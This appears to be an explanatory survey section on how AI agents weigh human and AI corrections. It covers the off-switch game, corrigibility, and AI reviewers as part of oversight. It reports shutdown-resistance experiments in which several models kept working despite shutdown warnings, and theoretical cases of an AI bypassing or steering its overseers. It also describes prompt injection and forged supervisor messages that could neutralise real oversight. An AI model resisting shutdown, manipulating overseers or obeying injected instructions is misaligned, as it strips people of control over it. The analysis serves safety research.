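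Keeping a label attached to a claim can make a large difference to how a model presents it. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it recognised 97 of 100 poorly sourced claims. When it answered from its own written summary, without the original pages, it presented 76 of the 100 as established. Attaching its earlier verdict as a separate label cut that number to 3. GPT-4o mini recognised only 23 of the claims, and with its own labels attached it presented 73 as established. Across four models, a wrong label led to the wrong conclusion in 159 of 164 cases. These labels described how well supported a claim was, not whether a human or an AI had made it.

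Labels showing where a claim came from must also stay attached as it passes between models. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes passing each claim along with its source, evidence and history, but leaves open whether these survive every stage of a chain. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) found no benchmark that tests a complete chain. If a label has already been lost, *Tokengeist* (2026) offers a way to trace a statement back through earlier turns of a conversation. On one dataset, tracing through several turns instead of one raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87%. This could help someone investigate a mistake, but it would come too late for an agent that had already acted on the statement.

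An agent that uses accuracy records to weigh a relayed message has to account for the messengers as well as the source. If a person is right 90% of the time and each of three agents relays the message correctly 95% of the time, the final message is right only about 77% of the time (0.9 × 0.95³). An agent that applies the person's 90% to the final message trusts it too much, while one that applies the last messenger's record is judging the messenger instead of the person who gave the advice.

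Checks work well when they concern a specific action. Sun and colleagues gave agents 64 handoffs, most of which no longer presented the restriction as binding, and the agents chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Prompting the agents to check for authorisation cut this to 1.6%, but left 95.3% of the handoffs damaged for the next reader. Restoring the full restriction eliminated forbidden actions and repaired the handoffs. In a related test, adding only an explicit instruction to stop also eliminated forbidden actions, while adding only the missing requirement left the rate at 73.4%. A correction that has to pass through several models should therefore state what not to do, as well as what is wrong.

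Sending a correction to every agent avoids relying on the handoffs. In the invented company, the human's note has to get past the summariser and the planner before the third agent can act on it, so its chance of affecting the action is 0.8³, or 0.51. If the third agent also receives the original, that chance rises to at least 0.8, and the chance for the AI's note rises from 0.73 to at least 0.9. Direct delivery stops the human's disadvantage from growing with each step, but it doesn't remove the difference in how the acting agent weighs the two notes. A person who withdraws a correction also has to reach every agent again, and Chu's summaries show that an agent can keep the old decision even after seeing the withdrawal.

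## What unequal weighting means for human correction and oversight

Even a correction that reaches the right agent intact has no effect unless the agent acts on it. Human oversight sometimes requires a model to stop, or to accept changes to its instructions or training, as well as to change its answers. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible system as one that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. One way to make a machine corrigible is to have it treat human corrections as good evidence, but this approach may fail if the machine gives human advice too little weight.

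### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that is considering a single action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human either permits it or presses the off switch. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but isn't sure whether the action is good or bad. Switching off is worth 0, so the robot's reason to wait is:

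incentive to wait = expected value if the human decides − the larger of (expected value of acting, 0)

If the human always permits good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, because the human will stop it if it is bad.

An invented example shows what changes when the human makes mistakes. Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, so acting at once is worth 0.2 on average. If the human decides wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth:

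0.6 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × e = 0.6 − e

Waiting is better than acting if e is below 0.4. This is another form of the two-option rule for advice, since the robot should defer only if the human's accuracy (1 − e) is higher than its own confidence (0.6).

Now suppose the human errs 10% of the time, but the robot estimates 45%. It calculates that waiting is worth 0.15 and acts without asking, although waiting is actually worth 0.5. The robot shares the human's goals and has the right odds for the action, so it bypasses the off switch only because it underrates the human.

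Overconfidence has the same effect. If the robot is confident to degree p that the action is good, acting is worth 2p − 1 and waiting is worth p − e, so it waits only if the human's error rate, e, is below 1 − p. A robot that is 60% sure waits for a human who errs less than 40% of the time, while one that is 95% sure waits only if the human errs less than 5% of the time. Seeing its own earlier answer raised Gemma's confidence by about 0.21. The same increase would take the robot from 60% to 81% sure, and it would then override anyone who errs more than 19% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also warn that a robot that is too unsure of everything is of little use.

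In their own version of a fallible human, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise:

probability of permitting the action = 1 / (1 + exp(−value / β))

Here β measures how error-prone the human is. With β at 1, the human decides wrongly 27% of the time when the action is worth +1 or −1, but only 5% of the time when it is worth +3 or −3. If a robot learned the human's error rate from trivial decisions and applied it to serious ones, it would underestimate the human's reliability on the decisions where correction matters most.

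For a robot whose beliefs about the action follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait splits into two parts:

incentive to wait = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability that the human overrules the robot

Responsiveness is how much more likely the human becomes to permit the action as its value rises. If the human's decisions had nothing to do with the action's value, responsiveness would be zero, and the robot would have every reason to prevent itself from being switched off. Giving human corrections no weight amounts to assuming that they are unrelated to the value of the action.

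Later work generalises the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any beliefs about the action's value and the human's errors. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

The game shows how discounting human advice could weaken corrigibility, but it doesn't show that this happens in current models. Nobody has shown that language models decide whether to obey by comparing expected values. In most of the experiments on users, the models gave the user too much weight. A model that prefers AI advice to human advice can still overrate both, and it would then accept too many human corrections.

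### When a machine should override a human

A robot is sometimes right to think a human is unreliable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that adults pose the same problem to a lesser degree. In its model, a human gives an order at each step, and the robot uses all the orders so far to estimate what the human wants before deciding whether to follow the latest one. Blind obedience is the best policy only if the human never gives a bad order. Otherwise, a robot with an accurate model of the human does better by sometimes disobeying. In the long run, its advantage over an obedient robot is largest with the people who make the most mistakes, although it learns what they want more slowly.

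This result depends on the robot's model being accurate. If the model leaves out something the human cares about, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than if it had followed every order. If the model includes things the human doesn't care about, the robot errs toward obedience and still does better than one that follows every order.

The robot can also misjudge how often the human errs, as it does in the off-switch example. The ideal robot starts with expectations about what people want and revises them in light of the orders. The less reliable it thinks the human is, the less it revises those expectations, so a wrong estimate of reliability changes what it does. Milli and colleagues compare it with a simpler robot that has no prior expectations and infers the preferences that make the orders most likely. If this robot overestimates the human's error rate, it scales up its estimate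 of every preference by the same factor, so it still chooses the same action.

The simpler robot's decisions therefore don't depend on how reliable it thinks the human is. It gives up some performance in exchange. The proof covers only humans who are less likely to make a mistake the more serious it is. Someone consistently wrong about one thing would still mislead the robot.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. They also suggest a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether an estimate of the human's preferences based on each order alone would have led it to obey. The answer should almost always be yes. If it isn't, the robot's model of the human is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying.

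### When the human knows less than the machine

The original off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that an AI may bypass even a perfectly rational human whose goals it shares.

In the main example, a human wants an AI to delete some files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the code it has is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

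| Operating system | Value of running legacy code | Value of running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks first, the human learns nothing about the code from its question. Running unknown code is worth an average of −1 on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so the human permits it only on version 2.0. The average value across both versions is then 1.

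The pair can do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Legacy code is worth +1 on average. When the AI asks, the human can infer that the code is modern and allows it only on version 2.0, so modern code averages +2.5. The overall average rises to +1.75. The AI now bypasses the human half the time, although it has neither bad goals nor a low opinion of the human's judgment.

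Garber and colleagues show that three obvious remedies can make an AI defer less often: giving the human more information, giving the AI less, and letting the two communicate through a limited channel. A full report solves the problem, because if the AI can tell the human everything it has observed, the human can safely make every decision. If a language model doubts a correction because the user hasn't seen the error log, it can do the equivalent by showing the user the log and letting the user decide.

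*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two more reasons why an AI might not defer. It might not value learning, or it might not be certain that it would learn people's actual preferences from them.

An overseer who knows very little can still be worth consulting about what it does know. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an agent repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask, while the overseer chooses whether to trust it or step in. The overseer can change the agent's action only if the agent asks. In a simulated grid with patches of lava, the overseer didn't know the agent's goal and chose at random among moves that avoided the lava. The agent still learned to ask when it was near lava, and it finished the task without stepping in any. If it had judged the overseer by overall skill at the task, it would have had little reason to ask.

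Overman and Bayati also tested the idea on more realistic tasks, such as granting guests access to a smart lock, and found fewer safety violations. But language models played both the human and the agent. The result shows that two models can learn to cooperate, but a model might not defer to a person in the same way.

### Complying while disagreeing

In the off-switch game, a machine accepts correction because it expects the human to be right. Soares and colleagues describe a more demanding property, corrigibility, with four conditions, none of which depends on how often the programmers are right. A corrigible system at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it changes itself or builds new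 systems.

A machine can be uncertain about details and still be badly wrong about the goal. Soares and colleagues imagine a system designed to maximise people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers assume they can complain if it does something alarming. The system might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and try to find out. It would still resist being turned off, because it would treat the programmers' objection as a mistake about what satisfies people.

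It is hard to make a machine indifferent to correction. Suppose a machine expects to achieve 10 units of its goal if it keeps running, there is a 30% chance that someone will press its shutdown button, and its designers give it 4 units for shutting down when told to. Its expected total is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 units. If it could block the button by giving up 1 unit, it would get 9, so it would block the button. If it got 20 units for shutting down instead, it would try to get someone to press the button. At exactly 10 units it has nothing to gain from either, but the designers would have to match the two values in every situation. None of the proposals that Soares and colleagues examined met all the requirements they set.

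In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) is less pessimistic and distinguishes two reasons why a machine might stop when asked. First, the request is evidence that something is going badly wrong, because people are more likely to ask a machine to stop when that is the case. Second, the machine may care about respecting the request itself. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat what it has found on a walk but drops it when told to.

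A machine might stop when people ask because the request is evidence of danger, or because it respects the request. Only the first reason depends on how much weight the machine gives to human judgment. Suppose a task has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and people ask the machine to stop before 90% of disasters and in 5% of other cases. Given a request to stop, the chance of disaster is about 1.8%. If the disaster would do 100 times as much harm as finishing the task would do good, the machine should stop. But a machine that thinks people ask almost at random, say 50% of the time before a disaster and 45% otherwise, would put the chance at only 0.11% and carry on. A machine that stops out of respect for the request would stop whichever estimate it made.

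This is the difference between evidential deference and compliance. A model that can comply while disagreeing might reply, "I still think the file is safe to delete, but I've stopped." The low weight it gives the user's judgment then does less damage, and the user learns that the model disagrees.

In the off-switch example, a machine loses little by deferring to an unreliable human. Always letting the human decide is worth 0.5 if the human errs 10% of the time and 0.15 if the human errs 45% of the time, while acting alone is worth 0.2 in both cases. Overriding the reliable human therefore loses 0.3, while obeying the unreliable one loses only 0.05. A machine that could perfectly estimate its own uncertainty about the human would take this into account without a rule requiring it to defer. The argument for a rule is that the machine's estimate may be wrong in ways it can't detect.

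Compliance isn't enough if the machine can influence what people ask for. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) therefore define corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an agent that regards its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected has a reason to make human intervention less likely. This applies even if its goal is human welfare, because it can steer the few people able to stop it, and do so without harming anyone. Clark accepts that people dispute how common such agents are, and that an agent uncertain about its goal may prefer to defer.

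Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, go furthest by proposing that human control be a model's single overriding aim. In one of their examples, an agent is told to throw away all the food in a pantry but gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. It fails their test because it is pursuing something other than its user's control. In another, an agent fails by refusing to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust. Potham and Harms would rely on separate technical limits to block certain harmful actions, and on qualifications and audits for the people in charge. Their proposal reduces the danger of a model underrating its user, but much more then depends on who the user is.

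### Tests of requests to stop

Thorstad considers a 2026 experiment by Schlatter and colleagues the most comprehensive test of whether models obey shutdown requests. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a message warning that running the command again would shut them down. OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 found a way to carry on in 88% to 95% of runs.

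Telling the models to comply with shutdown requests cut the rate of resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67% when the prompt added that it should comply even if this interrupted the task, and fell to 2% only when the prompt said that this instruction took priority over any other. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models either by explaining how to shut down or by giving the reason for the shutdown.

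These results suggest that most of the models were resolving a conflict between instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. If the resistance had come from giving human judgment little weight, clearer wording should have made less difference. Thorstad adds that nothing harmful depended on the task, that this is one study of one task, and that most of the remaining resistance came from a single model.

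The comparisons Thorstad describes varied what the models were told but not whether the source was a person or an AI system. To measure the effect of the source, an experimenter could send a model the same request to stop from a human operator and from an AI overseer, and state that both have the authority to make it. Half the requests should be mistaken. The experimenter should record separately whether the model stops and whether it still rates the action as right, since the source might affect the model's rating without affecting whether it stops.

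A second version could give neither sender any authority. If the model still stopped more often for the human, it would be treating human status as authority, and anyone who claimed to be human could exploit that.

### The danger of too much deference

A model that accepts every human correction would not be safe, because the people correcting it are sometimes wrong and sometimes not who they say they are. The experiments on labels and sources show that many models readily accept a wrong answer when it is attributed to an "expert" or a "verified source".

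An attacker can type the same labels. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) explains that language models don't reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text in their context, so an agent that reads a web page or an email may obey an instruction hidden in it. In one benchmark it describes, such attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent built on GPT-4, and more often when the attackers reinforced the hidden instruction. GPT-4 is an old model, but this weakness matters more as agents gain access to email, files and money.

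False claims to be human also make real human corrections less useful. Suppose genuine supervisors are right 90% of the time, but some messages in their name are forgeries that are always wrong. The robot in the off-switch example should defer only if the messages it receives are right more than 60% of the time. If more than a third of the messages are forged and the robot can't tell which, it should ignore them all, even the genuine ones. An attacker who can't take control of a system might therefore still be able to stop its supervisors from correcting it by sending enough forgeries.

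It is better to verify the sender by a means that text can't imitate, such as a separate channel that only supervisors can use. Adjusting how much the model trusts humans can't solve the problem, because raising that trust also makes the model more likely to follow forged messages, while lowering it makes the model more likely to ignore real supervisors.

A model can also require less proof for a request to stop than for an approval to go ahead. In the example, the robot loses 0.2 on average when it obeys a forged request to stop, and 1 when it acts on a forged approval of a bad action. It usually makes sense to stop right away and check the request afterwards, but to check an approval before acting on it. The exceptions are tasks where stopping is dangerous, such as driving in fast traffic.

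### Rules about whom models should heed

A model that complies without agreeing needs a way to decide whose instructions to follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, tells them to follow a chain of command. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes this as a framework for deciding which instructions apply in a given situation. OpenAI updated the spec in August 2026, but none of the changes named in its *Model Release Notes* concerns messages from other AI agents.

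These documents describe how OpenAI intends its models to behave. The 2025 version acknowledges that the models in OpenAI's products did not yet fully reflect the spec, so their actual behaviour has to be tested separately.

A chain of command determines who may give orders, but being higher in it doesn't make someone more likely to be right. Suppose a testing agent tells a coding agent that a function fails on empty lists. This is evidence the coding agent can check, whatever the testing agent's rank. If the testing agent also asks it to delete the old backups, the coding agent needs to know whether anyone with authority over the backups has approved that. A user who tells the agent to stop has the authority to do so even if their reason is mistaken.

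A model can confuse a source's authority to instruct it with the source's accuracy. If it assumes its user is right because the user has authority, it will repeat the user's factual mistakes. If it obeys whichever source has the best record of accuracy, it may well end up taking instructions from another AI system. As AI advisors become more accurate, this second mistake will become more likely and will weaken human control more.

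### AI reviewers

People can't check everything that agents do, so developers use other models as reviewers. Because the reviewer is often checking on a person's behalf, the weight that models give to AI criticism becomes part of human oversight.

When an AI reviewer does most of the checking, a bias against AI criticism can leave more faults unfixed than an equally large bias against human criticism. Suppose a person checks 5% of an agent's actions and finds 90% of the faults in them, while an AI reviewer checks the other 95% and finds 70%. The agent fixes 95% of the faults that the person reports. If it also fixes 90% of the faults that the AI reports, it fixes 64% of all its faults. If it discounts AI criticism and fixes only 60% of the faults that the AI reports, the total falls to 44%. Making the agent fix every fault that the person reports would add only 0.2 percentage points.

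Discounting AI criticism also has benefits, because reviewers raise false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 100 actions are faulty, and the reviewer flags 70% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. It would raise 7 correct objections and 9 mistaken ones. An agent that gave in to every objection would spoil more actions than it fixed, but ignoring them all would fix nothing. The agent should treat each objection as a reason to recheck the action, whether the reviewer is an AI or a human with the same record.

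When an AI reviewer tends to make the same mistakes as the agent it reviews, the agent should discount the reviewer's approval but not its objections. If the two are equally accurate on a yes/no question and disagree, each is right half the time, however strongly their mistakes are correlated.

The relative weight of human and AI advice matters most when the two conflict. Return to the robot that is 60% sure its action is good. An AI reviewer that is right 80% of the time says to go ahead, and a human who is right 90% of the time says to stop. If all three make independent mistakes, the odds that the action is good are:

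1.5 × 4 / 9 = 0.67

That is a probability of 0.40, so the robot should stop. If it treats the human as only 80% accurate, the human and the reviewer cancel out, the probability returns to 0.60, and the robot goes ahead. Underrating the human would do no harm if the robot knew that the reviewer's judgments merely repeated its own. It would then ignore the approval, and the probability would be 0.27, so it would still stop. A modest bias against humans that would not override a human correction on its own can therefore do so when the robot also overrates the agreement of similar models.

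People can also give authority to an AI reviewer. If a hospital appoints an AI monitor to halt a drug-dispensing agent, the monitor's order to stop carries the hospital's authority, and an agent that ignores the order because it came from an AI is disobeying the hospital. The agent can still doubt the monitor's reasons and report its disagreement to the staff. But the hospital gave the monitor authority only to halt the agent, so the monitor should not be able to cancel a stop order from the staff.

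If agents disregard AI reviewers, people have to step in more often, which can lead to approval fatigue. Syed and colleagues list this among the problems of systems that rely on human sign-off. Someone who has to approve hundreds of routine actions a day may stop reading them, and their error rate, which the agent may already have overestimated, then rises.
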